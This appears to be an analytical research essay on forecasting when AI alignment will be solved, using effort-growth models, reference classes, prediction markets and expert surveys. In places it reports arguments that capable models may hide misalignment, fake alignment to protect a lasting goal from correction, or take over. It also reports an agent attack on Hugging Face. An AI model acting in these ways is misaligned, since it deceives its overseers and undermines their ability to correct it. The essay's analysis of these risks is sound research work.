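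The alignment workforce could grow by 50% a year, at least for a while. Some technology companies have grown that fast for several years, and people want to join the field. MATS had 460 applicants for its summer 2023 programme and more than 1,220 a year later. Funding reportedly limits the field more than a lack of candidates does. But going from 10% to finished at that rate would require a workforce about 21 times as large by autumn 2033, and experienced researchers would have to spend time training the many newcomers.

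If the field is really growing by 26% a year, alignment in the less ambitious case also takes less time, 7 to 10 years instead of 9 to 13.

### Whether effort turns into progress

These dates are based on the assumption that a person-year always produces the same amount of progress. A reader of *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* objected that researchers today achieve more in a year than people did in the 1800s, because they have better tools and learn of each other's results sooner. The author replied that he had based his 10% mostly on progress since about 2021, when researchers already had these advantages.

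That answers the objection for the completion dates. The objection still applies to the comparison with steam engines, but if the reader is right, the comparison becomes more pessimistic. Suppose one modern person-year is worth three Victorian ones. The 10,000 person-years spent on alignment would then equal 30,000 Victorian ones, enough to finish steam-engine safety. Since alignment isn't finished, it must be the harder problem.

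Progress could also slow down as researchers use up the easier ideas. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) expects diminishing returns from extra work on reducing existential risks. In a simple model of this, progress grows with the square root of effort, so doubling progress takes four times the work. A field that is 10% done then needs 100 times its present total effort, instead of ten times. At 20% annual growth, the wait becomes 25 years, or 18 years if the field is 20% done.

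The last part of the work may also be larger than it looks. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* quotes an old joke among engineers that the first 80% of a job takes 80% of the time and the other 20% takes the other 80%. It predicts a long final stage in which researchers know roughly what to do but have to keep reducing the chance of failure until it is low enough to bet humanity's future on. Boiler inspections played a similar part in steam-engine safety and took more work than the science.

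If the joke were literally true, the job would take 160% of the planned effort. At 20% growth, this would delay completion by only 2.6 years, because the field would be so large by then. In general, if the work turns out to be *m* times as large as the forecaster thought, steady growth delays completion by

ln(*m*) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

At 20% annual growth, doubling the work required adds 3.8 years, and multiplying it by ten adds 12.6. Even if solving alignment took as much work as Apollo, 3.5 million person-years, the field would get there in about 32 years from a starting total of 10,000, in 2058. However, it would then need more than 600,000 people, several hundred times its present size. Growth would probably stop long before that, unless governments funded the field as they did Apollo or AI systems did most of the work.

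The assumption most likely to fail is that the share of parts solved matches the share of work done. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of its difficulty. If alignment consists of ten parts and researchers have solved nine, they might call it 90% done. But if the tenth part is making the other nine work on a system more intelligent than its supervisors, they may have done very little of the work.

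Someone who places alignment near P versus NP on Olah's scale usually believes, roughly, that most current work won't carry over to superintelligence, and that the advance that matters is one few people are looking for or nobody has thought of. If they're right, most of the person-years so far have brought the solution no closer.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives two reasons to doubt this. The first is that safety in most fields comes from adding many precautions and fixing many small faults. The paper says alignment will probably be more like air safety than like cryptography, where a single discovery can settle a problem. But engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second chance to learn from failure with superintelligence.

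His second reason concerns human motivation. Evolution leads people to form families partly through hormones such as oxytocin. He understands how this works and thinks he could have resisted it, but he is happily married and never wanted to. So a simple mechanism can motivate someone intelligent enough to understand it, and perhaps one could also motivate a superintelligence. The example also supports the opposite view, because evolution selects for leaving as many descendants as possible, yet he has never become a sperm donor. He concludes that developers need to do better than evolution did, and that there is a "vast and dangerous gap" between his experience and a tested method.

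### Easy so far, or easy

Researchers who know the field well disagree about how much work remains. They mostly agree that aligning present models has gone better than many people expected, but they disagree about whether this is evidence about more capable models.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked at the safety organisations Redwood Research and FAR.AI, is among the most optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he quit his job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough because models learn human values from their training text and developers can learn from many failures. Developers will have that chance, he argues, because no new model will suddenly be powerful enough to take over. Training a model is expensive, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one model to the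 next has been smooth.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, moved in the same direction in January. He lowered his probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. If he is right, most of the risk reduction that alignment could have provided, measured against his earlier estimate, has already happened.

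Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods for flaws, agrees that most current models are "pretty well aligned". But he thinks the problem could still be as hard as Apollo, because researchers have met only the easy versions of its main difficulties (Hubinger, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). If developers only had to train away bad behaviour they could easily detect, he would place alignment between trivial and the steam engine, and he would expect them to succeed.

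One hard part of alignment is supervising work too advanced for people to judge. Developers haven't had to do this yet because people can still read and assess what today's models do.

Another is that models may get better at hiding misalignment. They learn to play many characters from the text they train on. Hubinger argues that a weak model plays a superintelligent AI badly, so training tends to select something closer to a villain from fiction, which is easy to spot. As models become more capable, training may favour characters modelled on how a real superintelligence would behave, including a misaligned one. A reader of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagreed, arguing that the misaligned characters will stay at a human level because they come from human text. The reader also pointed out that researchers have detected deception very successfully by examining the internal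 workings of a model deliberately trained to deceive.

Hubinger worries most about training models to pursue goals over a long time, for example by running a business for months. Such training rewards a model for gaining money and influence. It may also give the model a lasting goal of its own, and therefore a reason to act aligned so that its developers don't change that goal. Once the model always acts aligned, the goal doesn't lower its score, so training doesn't correct it. In early 2024, Hubinger gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, the highest of the three routes to misalignment he considered. He wrote in 2025 that developers had barely begun this kind of training, so good behaviour in existing models was little evidence of how it would turn out.

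Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, holds a position between the two. He told Transformer that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman. But he thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says basic methods for supervising more capable systems have worked better than he expected, though he too thinks much will break down once models are far beyond human level.

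Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple took their positions before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Garriga-Alonso could reply that the attack fits his argument, because people discovered it, survived it and changed their safeguards. The attack still counts against the idea that current methods already work, since capable agents under ordinary training did something their developers plainly didn't want. It can't settle the argument with Hubinger, because he worries about models that hide their misalignment, and these agents left plenty of evidence.

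The dispute affects the estimated alignment date because the date depends on how much of the work is done. Garriga-Alonso's view implies that close to 100% is. Hubinger and Leike don't give a number, and would find it hard to, because researchers can't measure a difficulty they haven't met yet. Even if little work remains, people may not do it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes Hubinger's confidence about the easy scenarios, arguing that developers could fail even in those unless they and governments take the risk of extinction more seriously.

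### How long comparable problems took

A forecaster who can't judge the share can look at how long people took to solve a group of similar problems, called a reference class.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has estimated how long mathematical conjectures take to resolve. Its researchers listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. Their statistical method also accounts for conjectures that are still open. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the results closely fit a constant hazard rate with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, half of conjectures are still open 117 years after being proposed, and half of those are still open after another 117.

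If alignment were solved at the same rate as these conjectures, it would have a 2.9% chance of being solved in the next five years and a 5.8% chance in the next ten. The 25 years since 2001 wouldn't change these odds, because the hazard rate is constant.

Bergal lists several biases in the data. People may remember an old conjecture mainly because someone proved it, which would make the half-life too short, or because it was unusually hard, which would make it too long. Few of the conjectures are very old, so the long end of the curve depends on little data.

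The larger problem is that alignment differs from a conjecture in ways that affect the date. A conjecture is a precise statement, and mathematicians can tell when they have proved it. Researchers can't yet state alignment so precisely, which should make it slower to solve. But many conjectures had only a handful of people working on them at any time. Even P versus NP, one of the most famous, has averaged about 55 to 110 full-time workers, according to estimates in the LessWrong post. Alignment has many more, which should bring the solution sooner.

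The half-life also reflects work that mathematicians did without much help from AI. Scientific American reports at least two cases in which a language model, with little human input, found an original proof for an unsolved problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. If mathematicians now resolve conjectures faster, the 2020 half-life is too long even for mathematics.

Comparing alignment with large engineering and science projects gives a much earlier date. In the comments on his analysis, McAleese offers several such comparisons, with numbers from ChatGPT. About 3,000 researchers worked on the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003. If all of them had worked on it full time throughout, it would have taken 39,000 person-years. With 10,000 person-years already done and 20% growth, alignment would reach that total in late 2033. Another of his comparisons is the fusion experiment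 ITER, which has had about 5,000 full-time workers since 2006. That makes up to 100,000 person-years so far, a total alignment would reach in late 2038.

McAleese takes these projects as evidence that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. But alignment researchers don't have as clear a goal as the genome biologists, who knew what a finished genome would look like before they started and could divide the work among some 20 centres. McAleese also notes that such comparisons range from one person for Newton's law of gravitation to 400,000 for Apollo, so the estimate depends mostly on which reference class the forecaster chooses.

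### When nobody knows the difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's method is for someone who doesn't know how much work a problem will take, even to within a factor of ten. He assumes that the problem has a fixed difficulty *D*, and that people solve it as soon as they have put in that much work. Someone this unsure of *D* has no reason to think 10,000 to 20,000 person-years more likely than 100,000 to 200,000. So he suggests giving each doubling of effort the same probability, up to some maximum.

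Let *z* be the work done so far and *y* the most that the problem could plausibly need. If people solve the problem by the time they have done *y*, the chance that they solve it by the time the total reaches *w* is

ln(*w*/*z*) / ln(*y*/*z*).

For alignment, *z* could be 10,000 person-years and *y* could be 3.5 million, the size of the Apollo program. Going from *z* to *y* takes eight and a half doublings, so each doubling has about a 12% chance of producing a solution.

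Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, turns this into a forecast over time. If the field grows at a steady rate, it doubles at regular intervals, so the solution is equally likely to come in any future year until the total reaches *y*. At 20% growth, reaching *y* takes 32 years, so the chance of a solution is 3.1% each year. Alignment then has a 16% chance of being solved by March 2031, and the median date is 2042.

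Large errors in the inputs cause much smaller errors in this result. If the maximum is a hundred times the size of Apollo, the chance by March 2031 falls from 16% to 9%. If the field has done only 3,600 person-years, the chance is 13%, and if it has done 27,000, it is 19%. The disagreement between Claude and ChatGPT barely affects the result. A 20% chance that the problem is impossible would reduce the 16% to 12%.

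The method is too optimistic about the next few years if the forecaster knows that the solution isn't close. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a problem with one part of unknown difficulty and another that is long but predictable. Nobody can solve the whole problem before finishing the predictable part, and the final stage of alignment could be like this.

Suppose she accepts that alignment is less than 40% done. The total effort then has to reach at least two and a half times its present size, which takes until March 2031 at 20% growth. This rules out a solution before the Metaculus median for general AI, which is November 2030. After March 2031, the chance of a solution is 3.7% each year, and her median date for one moves to 2044. If growth had jumped to 50% in March 2026, a solution would become possible in late 2029, but the chance of one by November 2030 would be only 7%. She can reach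 this result without knowing how hard alignment is, as long as she is confident about the 40% and expects that AI won't greatly speed up the research first.

Cotton-Barratt also describes a version with no maximum, which uses a Pareto distribution. The chance that the problem is still unsolved when the total reaches *w* is then (*z*/*w*)^*α*, where a smaller *α* means a harder problem. If the total grows at a steady rate, the chance of a solution in any year, given that the problem is still unsolved, is constant. At 20% yearly growth, that chance is 17% if *α* is 1 and 3.6% if *α* is 0.2. He thinks a plausible maximum is easier to estimate than *α*, which has no obvious everyday meaning.

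Both versions spread the probability smoothly, but some people think alignment is either fairly easy or nearly impossible, as the two peaks in Olah's curve for Anthropic suggest. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers the same kind of belief about whether humanity's future will go very well. It concludes that extra work is somewhat less valuable under such a belief, because the work can't change much if success is almost certain or almost out of reach.

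A median date is also unreliable when a forecaster is split between two very different estimates. Suppose she thinks alignment will take either 30,000 person-years, as steam-engine safety did, or 3.5 million, as Apollo did. At 20% growth, alignment would be solved in 2032 in the first case and 2058 in the second. Her median is 2032 if she gives the easier case a 51% chance, but 2058 if she gives it 49%. She would tell people more by reporting both dates and the probability of each.

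## What forecasters, specialists and laboratories have predicted

Calculating an alignment date from effort or difficulty relies heavily on the forecaster's own guesses, so it may help to compare the result with other people's predictions. Few people have predicted a year, however. They have mostly answered narrower questions, such as whether anyone will solve the control problem before weak AGI, whether OpenAI will claim success by a deadline, or how many specialists will be satisfied with the alignment methods available in 2029.

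### Solving the control problem before weak AGI

On 10 April 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a 10% chance that the control problem would be solved before weak AGI. Their median date for weak AGI was 2037, which the Metaculus contest essay judged too late. In an undated later copy of the Metaculus question *Will the control problem be solved*, 212 forecasters gave a median of 1% and a mean of 4.5%. If both figures weight forecasters equally, the more hopeful half must average at least 8%, so the forecasters disagree more than the median alone suggests.

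The forecast had fallen to 1% by October 2024, when a Metaculus page by the user Haifisch listed it beside a median of April 2028 for weak AGI. The earlier AGI date probably explains most of the fall. Suppose the solution and weak AGI have constant yearly rates of arrival, *x* and *y*, so that the chance of the solution coming first is *x* / (*x* + *y*). In April 2022 the median wait for weak AGI was about 15 years, so *y* was ln(2)/15, or 4.6%. A 10% chance that the solution comes first then implies that *x* was about 0.5%. By October 2024 the median wait was three and a half years, so *y* was about 20%. With *x* unchanged, the solution would have had a 2.5% chance of coming first.

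To get from 2.5% to 1%, forecasters would also have had to lower *x* from 0.5% to 0.2% a year. Some of them may have become more pessimistic about alignment, or different people may have been forecasting. Either way, the drop from 10% to 1% doesn't mean forecasters lost nine tenths of their confidence in alignment research.

### Why the 2022 figures were six times apart

Apart Research published its 59% in September 2022, five months after the essay recorded 10%. The change in AGI forecasts explains little of the gap, since the median was 2037 in April and 2039 in the forecast that reproduces the 59%.

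A later alignment date doesn't explain it either. If the alignment curve were centred on 2057 instead of 2037, alignment would still have a 35% chance of coming first under the same AGI forecast. No alignment date before 2100 could lower that chance to 10%, because the forecast gave a 17% chance that AGI would arrive after 2100 or never, and alignment would come first in all those cases.

The main difference must be that Apart Research's curve treated an eventual solution as certain, while Metaculus forecasters could doubt that there would ever be one. They also had to predict whether people would credibly consider the problem solved, which is a stricter test than whether a working method exists. A forecaster who accepted the 2057 date would reach 10% if she thought there was about a 70% chance that nobody would ever solve the problem or that people wouldn't recognise the solution. She could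 also reach 10% with a smaller chance of either if she expected the dates of AGI and an alignment solution to be linked, for example because AGI would be late only if AI research in general had stalled.

The 2037 date came from a few people at one meeting, so one more participant could have moved it by years. The Metaculus forecasters were answering the question that people now compare with the 59%, and they expected the platform to score their forecasts. The 10% is the better 2022 forecast of whether alignment would come first, though it reflects whether a solution would be recognized as much as whether one would be found.

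### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Its goal was to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* called this "incredibly ambitious" and did not promise success, but it expressed optimism because early experiments had produced promising ideas, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems in existing models.

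Leike discussed the plan that month in a podcast interview, AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would first build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, so the four years had to cover both stages.

OpenAI also committed 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be spent over the four years. This was a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the 20% committed in 2023 would be 2.5% of the total in 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never fulfilled even this commitment.

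The team lasted ten months. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), both leaders left in May 2024, and Leike sharply criticised the company as he went. OpenAI told Axios that it had begun moving the team's work into its other research groups some weeks earlier. Leike now works at Anthropic, whose experiments with automated alignment researchers test an early version of the team's plan.

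OpenAI's goal is one of the few public targets for solving alignment that has a date, but the company never gave a probability of meeting it, and a goal can be worth announcing even if it will probably fail. Suppose a reader in 2023 took OpenAI's optimism to mean a 60% chance. That forecast could be graded with the Brier score, a common method that takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where "Yes" counts as 1, "No" counts as 0, and lower scores are better. If OpenAI announces nothing by the deadline, the reader will score 0.6², or 0.36. Someone who said 10% will score 0.01, and someone who said 1% will score 0.0001.

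In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that OpenAI would announce a solution to alignment by 30 June 2027. NMorrison had posed the question, and 215 people had answered it. The forecast was still 1% in June 2026, with 218 people. It is low partly because OpenAI would have to make the announcement itself, and it no longer has a team dedicated to that goal. The company has since become more cautious. Its *AI progress and recommendations* argues that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly, which "requires more technical work".

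Two Manifold markets resolved "No" before the deadline. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, with 163 traders, resolved on 17 May, and *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, with 108, resolved on 20 May. The second market's rules required a "No" if the team dissolved or reorganised and Yudkowsky didn't believe it had already succeeded. These results are good evidence that the team ended without a solution, but little evidence about whether four years would have been enough if the team had kept its leaders and its computing power.

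Traders have been more optimistic about a slightly later date. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* gave a 21% chance that the company would say so before 2030. This is consistent with the Metaculus forecast only if the chance of such a claim is about 1% in the year to June 2027 and then about 9% a year until the end of 2029. Such a rise is possible if automated alignment research is about to speed up sharply. A more likely explanation is that one or two optimists set the price, since only 12 people had traded in the market. The companion market on whether OpenAI will admit that it doesn't know how had 24 traders.

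### What specialists expect

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) came closest to surveying researchers on whether alignment or AGI will come first. In spring 2024, about 125 alignment researchers rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". Most of them also didn't expect AGI within five years, so short timelines alone don't explain their pessimism.

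"Somewhat disagree" is hard to turn into a probability, because one person might choose it at 40% and another at 10%. The statement also concerned *current* research, so a researcher could disagree with it and still expect a new idea or help from AI to solve the problem in time. But respondents weren't very enthusiastic about getting AI to solve it, and preferred testing models and studying their internal workings to approaches like Superalignment.

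Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all respondents through a post on LessWrong. Most were under 30, and about 60% had worked on alignment for less than two years, though 18% led or helped lead an alignment organisation. The survey's sponsor, AE Studio, wanted to pursue neglected approaches and took the pessimistic answers as a reason to do so. The answers may still be right, but AE Studio's interest in them is a reason for another group to repeat the survey.

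Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) asks forecasters what share of experts will consider the alignment techniques of that time sufficient. The next table gives the forecasts for four copies of the question.

| Copy | Median forecast | Middle 50% | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 24% | 15% to 34% | 14 |
| March 2025 | 30% | 18% to 50% | 25 |
| September 2025 | 41% | 22% to 55% | 35 |
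| June 2026 | 20% | | 37 |

A figure of 20% means that the typical forecaster expects one expert in five to be satisfied, not that there is a 20% chance that someone will have solved alignment. If solving alignment meant satisfying most experts, the chance could be much lower than 20%, since fewer than half of the forecasters expected that many to be satisfied even in September 2025, when the forecasts were highest.

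The forecast halved between September 2025 and June 2026, while the number of forecasters rose by only two. Two new people can barely move the median of 37 people's forecasts, so earlier forecasters must have changed their minds, unless the platform was giving more weight to recent forecasts. The attack on Hugging Face can't be the reason, because it happened in July. In such a small group, a handful of people could have caused the change, so neither the rise in 2025 nor the later fall is good evidence of a trend in expert opinion.

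Specialists surveyed in 2026 mostly gave views that bear only indirectly on when alignment might be solved. In February, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk answered questions before a summit. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. The organisers didn't ask when, or whether, anyone would solve alignment.

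Some answers suggest that respondents think a later AGI would leave more time for alignment. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of a misaligned AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. People with earlier AGI dates also tended to think catastrophe more likely, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the AGI date accounts for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. The rest must come from other things, which could include disagreement about how hard alignment is.

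Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, asked for opinions on statements about alignment, including the claim that robust alignment requires developers to intervene during pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. In the comments, Brazilek explained that "disagree" covers both people who think later training is enough and people who think alignment needs an entirely new approach. Someone in the first group who expects a solution within a few years could therefore give the same answer as someone in the second who expects to wait decades. One commenter who didn't expect any current approach to work called it the wrong question.

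The respondents didn't share a definition of alignment either. One pointed out that some people mean an AI that acts roughly as a well-intentioned person would, while others want something far more sophisticated based on decision theory. Tidmarsh replied that "robust alignment" was deliberately vague, so that people could apply their own view of what that requires. The vagueness makes the poll easy to answer, but any date from it would average answers to different questions.

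The next round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, had a panel of 15 alignment researchers, including Scott Alexander, and most of its claims about the future cover the next two years. One statement is that safety and alignment benchmarks will become useless, meaning that people should no longer treat their results as evidence of how models behave outside tests. The panel had already answered when the poll opened to everyone else, but the organisers had not yet published the results. If the panel agreed with the statement, it was predicting that researchers will lose one of their main ways of knowing how close they are to a solution.

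A commenter declined to take part because his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. For the statement about benchmarks, he asked how many benchmarks it meant, which ones, and how useless they would have to be. He suggested writing each question precisely enough for Metaculus, though he accepted that fewer people would then answer.

Individual specialists have been more willing to say whether alignment can be solved than when. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in December that he believed people could build safe, aligned AI but wouldn't do so without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer. On this view, the date depends as much on legislators as on researchers, which is another reason specialists might hesitate to name a year.

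### How alignment would figure in a good outcome

In Manifold's market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, people bet on what the reason will be if AGI turns out well. Yudkowsky wrote most of the answers. One is that humanity delays AI long enough, and works desperately enough on alignment, that "alignment gets solved first". The next table gives the prices of this answer and the main alternatives in two copies of the market, both from after July 2025.

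| Reason for the good outcome | 559 traders | 593 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Something simple works, such as training on human data and rewarding kindness | 17% | 19% |
| AI improves gradually enough for people to learn from earlier systems | 8% | 18% |
| Something wonderful that no other answer describes | 8% | 16% |
| Ordinary alignment work succeeds within the leader's head start | 15% | 9% |
| AI does the alignment research | 13% | 9% |
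| Humanity delays AI and solves alignment first | 5% | 6% |
| A new kind of AI, much easier to align, overtakes today's | 9% | 6% |

The 6% is conditional on AGI having an okay outcome. If the chance of an okay outcome is 50%, the chance of getting one for this reason is 3%. An outcome counts as "okay" only if existing people don't die or suffer another awful fate and the future achieves at least 20% of the greatest value it could have had, so even a comfortable future could fall short.

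The 6% covers only the scenario in which people delay AI and make a tremendous effort, so it isn't the probability that alignment comes first, given a good outcome. Alignment could also come before AGI if ordinary work succeeds, if AI does the research, or if a new kind of AI is easier to align. Counting those answers raises the share to 30%, and adding the answer that a simple method just works raises it to 49%. The traders don't say which of these solutions would arrive before AGI, so the probability could be anywhere from 6% to 49%.

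Metaculus forecasts from April 2022 allow a similar comparison. Forecasters gave a 10% chance that someone would solve the control problem before weak AGI, and a 59% chance that the arrival of AI much smarter than people would be positive. (This matches Apart Research's figure by coincidence.) Even if every early solution led to a good outcome, only 17% (10/59) of good outcomes would involve one. Forecasters on both platforms apparently expect most good outcomes to come about another way, perhaps through people solving alignment after weak AGI but before superintelligence.

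A small prediction market is consistent with this. In Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, ten traders gave a 35% chance that, one year after AGI, leading developers and leading AI systems will agree on a plan for keeping further development safe. That is much higher than 1%, but ten traders are too few to put much weight on their estimate, and a plan they agree on may not work.

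### Whether these questions reward accuracy

Forecasting platforms work best when people make many predictions, learn the results soon, and gain or lose something depending on their accuracy. Questions about alignment meet few of these conditions. A trader on Manifold's okay-outcome market complained that it would probably be less accurate than usual because "you can't collect if you're dead".

For questions such as whether alignment comes before AGI, it is possible to calculate how much this matters. Let *p* be a forecaster's real probability that alignment comes first. If AGI comes first instead, let *d* be the chance of a catastrophe that prevents anyone from being scored or paid. Someone who cares only about her score in the cases where she receives one should report

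*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

If *d* is 50%, a forecaster who believes alignment has a 20% chance of coming first does best by reporting 33%, and one who believes the chance is 1% should report about 2%. This distortion makes forecasts too optimistic, so it can't explain why they are so low. It should also be small for the Metaculus question, since weak AGI is a low bar and will probably arrive while forecasters can still collect their points.

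The trader's objection is even weaker for the market it was aimed at, which already assumes a good outcome. None of the reasons in that market pays out after a catastrophe, so traders can ignore catastrophes when comparing them.

The long wait is a larger problem there. Suppose a bet on an answer costs 6 and pays 100 in ten years if the answer is correct. A trader who thinks its chance is 12% expects to double her money, a return of about 7% a year. A trader who thinks its chance is 1% can bet against it for 94 and expects to get back 99, or only about 0.5% a year. Optimists about an unlikely answer therefore have more reason to trade than sceptics, so low prices such as the 6% may stay too high. One trader on the market offered to help another leave his position so he could use the money "on things that resolve sooner".

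Manifold uses play money, so traders can bet for reasons other than accurate forecasting without losing real money. The trader who received that offer said that he bet mainly to convey information to people with influence over research. In a version of the market on Manifold where users write the answers, the two leaders were "We create a truth economy", with a link to a market about that idea, at 15%, and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", which refers to the same trader, at 14%. Those prices should not be read as probabilities, and they are a reason to be careful with the more serious version too. The creator of another Manifold duplicate wanted traders to be able to bet against individual answers.

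Some people have tried to fix this. A commenter on *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work* proposed paying expert forecasters to trade in real-money markets on alignment, and another replied that US law at the time prohibited nearly all such markets. Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060* was set up to cancel its bets and then settle them again in 2060. One of its traders argued that people can still profit from such markets before they resolve, because prices move as AI develops. An early buyer can double her money by selling when the price of an answer rises from 6 to 12, but she has then profited from predicting other traders' opinions, which could all be wrong. Another trader doubted that anyone in 2060 would be able to tell why humanity had avoided doom.

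The Metaculus question on weak AGI should involve a much shorter wait, since the median date is now September 2027, but its result will be weak evidence about which forecasters were right. A "No", which nearly everyone expects, is only 1.1 times as likely under a 1% forecast as under a 10% forecast (0.99/0.90). It would take 32 independent questions of the same kind, all resolving "No", to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, and there is only one. A "No" would count more heavily against a 59% forecast, since it is about 2.4 times as likely under the 1% forecast, but that is still weak evidence.

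A "Yes" would be far more informative, and scientific problems are occasionally solved sooner than forecasters expect. In late 2020, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that AI would predict the shapes of proteins to a high standard before 2031, or about 15% a year. DeepMind's AlphaFold did it almost immediately, and the forecast jumped to 99%. But researchers could check AlphaFold's predictions against shapes measured in experiments. If someone solved alignment just as suddenly, forecasters might argue for years about whether the question should resolve "Yes".

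Forecasting platforms can also ask about events that happen sooner and are easier to check. In September 2025, forecasters gave a 64% chance that some leading AI laboratory would have no internal safety team in 2026, and by June Metaculus had resolved the question "Yes". In June, 51 forecasters gave an 11% chance that laboratories would collaborate at least a little on safety in 2030. These forecasts can build a track record within a few years, and they concern conditions that affect the pace of alignment research.

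Choosing events that stay connected to the alignment date is difficult. In 2022, Metaculus had questions on the number of AI safety papers, which had reached 560 in the year to January 2022. Forecasters expected the average yearly number to at least double over the five years from 2021, but their ten-year forecast was less than twice their five-year one, which implied that output would later fall. The essay called this implausible and suggested that the search terms would probably go out of date as researchers adopted new ones. Even a perfect forecast of such a count could therefore show only how often researchers will use certain words.

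## What the order of arrival says about risk and planning

Forecasters seem to think the outcome can be good even if nobody solves the control problem before weak AGI, so a 1% chance of an early solution doesn't mean a 99% chance of disaster. In April 2022, Metaculus forecasts gave a 10% chance of an early solution and a 59% chance of a good outcome. Assuming that similar people answered both questions, the chance of a good outcome if there was no early solution was at least (59 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 54%.

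### Four possible outcomes

A catastrophe could follow the arrival of AGI even if people have solved alignment by then, and it might not follow even if they haven't.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved before AGI | Every developer uses the method, and AI systems do what people intend | A terrorist uses an obedient AI to design a virus, or one developer skips the method to save time |
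| Alignment not solved before AGI | The first AGI is too weak to take over, and researchers solve alignment before superintelligence | A misaligned AGI builds a more capable successor, which takes over |

A solution doesn't guarantee safety, because people with terrible goals could use it and reckless companies could ignore it.

A late solution also doesn't guarantee catastrophe. A reader of Lifland's *Forecasting thread* (2022) asked whether a misaligned AGI would always cause an existential catastrophe. Lifland replied that he wasn't confident the first one would, especially if "AGI" meant something fairly weak. He still thought people would very likely need to solve alignment eventually.

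In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) doesn't see how the probability of extinction could be below 25% on the current path. He thinks that unless people start taking the problem far more seriously, alignment will be solved in time only by luck, if at all.

To turn the order of arrival into a risk, a forecaster needs two more numbers. Let *a* be the probability that alignment comes first, *c*₁ the risk of catastrophe if it does, and *c*₂ the risk if it doesn't. Then

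P(catastrophe) = *a* × *c*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *c*₂.

Suppose *a* is 36%, as in the earlier example, *c*₁ is 10% and *c*₂ is 40%. The total risk is then 29%. A research programme that raised *a* to 43% would lower the risk by about two percentage points. If *c*₂ were only 15%, the same programme would lower it by about a third of a percentage point.

When *a* is 1%, the total is almost exactly *c*₂, whatever *c*₁ is. So two forecasters can agree on the 1% while one expects a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other expects 90%.

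### Adjusting P(doom) for a possible solution

In the 2022 post that produced the 59% estimate, Apart Research also tried to work out what it meant for risk. The group first collected P(doom) figures, which are informal estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, from 24 AI safety researchers. The mean was 28.73%. The group then assumed that a solution to alignment would have a 90% chance of leading to human flourishing.

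If *F*(*t*) is the chance that someone has solved alignment by year *t*, the adjusted risk from an AGI that arrives that year is

28.73% × [1 − 0.9 × *F*(*t*)].

The post shows the results as a curve. These are some points on it, using the 2037 bell curve for alignment.

| AGI arrives in | Chance that alignment came first | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 25% |
| 2032 | 31% | 21% |
| 2037 | 50% | 16% |
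| 2047 | 84% | 7% |
| 2057 | 98% | 3% |

Replacing *F*(*t*) with the overall 58.73% averages over all the AGI dates and gives an adjusted risk of about 13.5%. The possibility of a solution appears to reduce the risk by more than half.

Part of this reduction depends on what happens in the 10% of cases where a solution doesn't lead to flourishing. The formula assumes the usual 28.73% risk for these cases. If they all ended in catastrophe, the average would be about 18%.

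A larger error is double counting. According to a footnote in the post, many P(doom) estimates already take AI safety work into account, though people rarely say so. A researcher who says 29% has probably considered the chance that someone solves alignment in time, so multiplying her estimate by the chance of no solution counts that chance twice.

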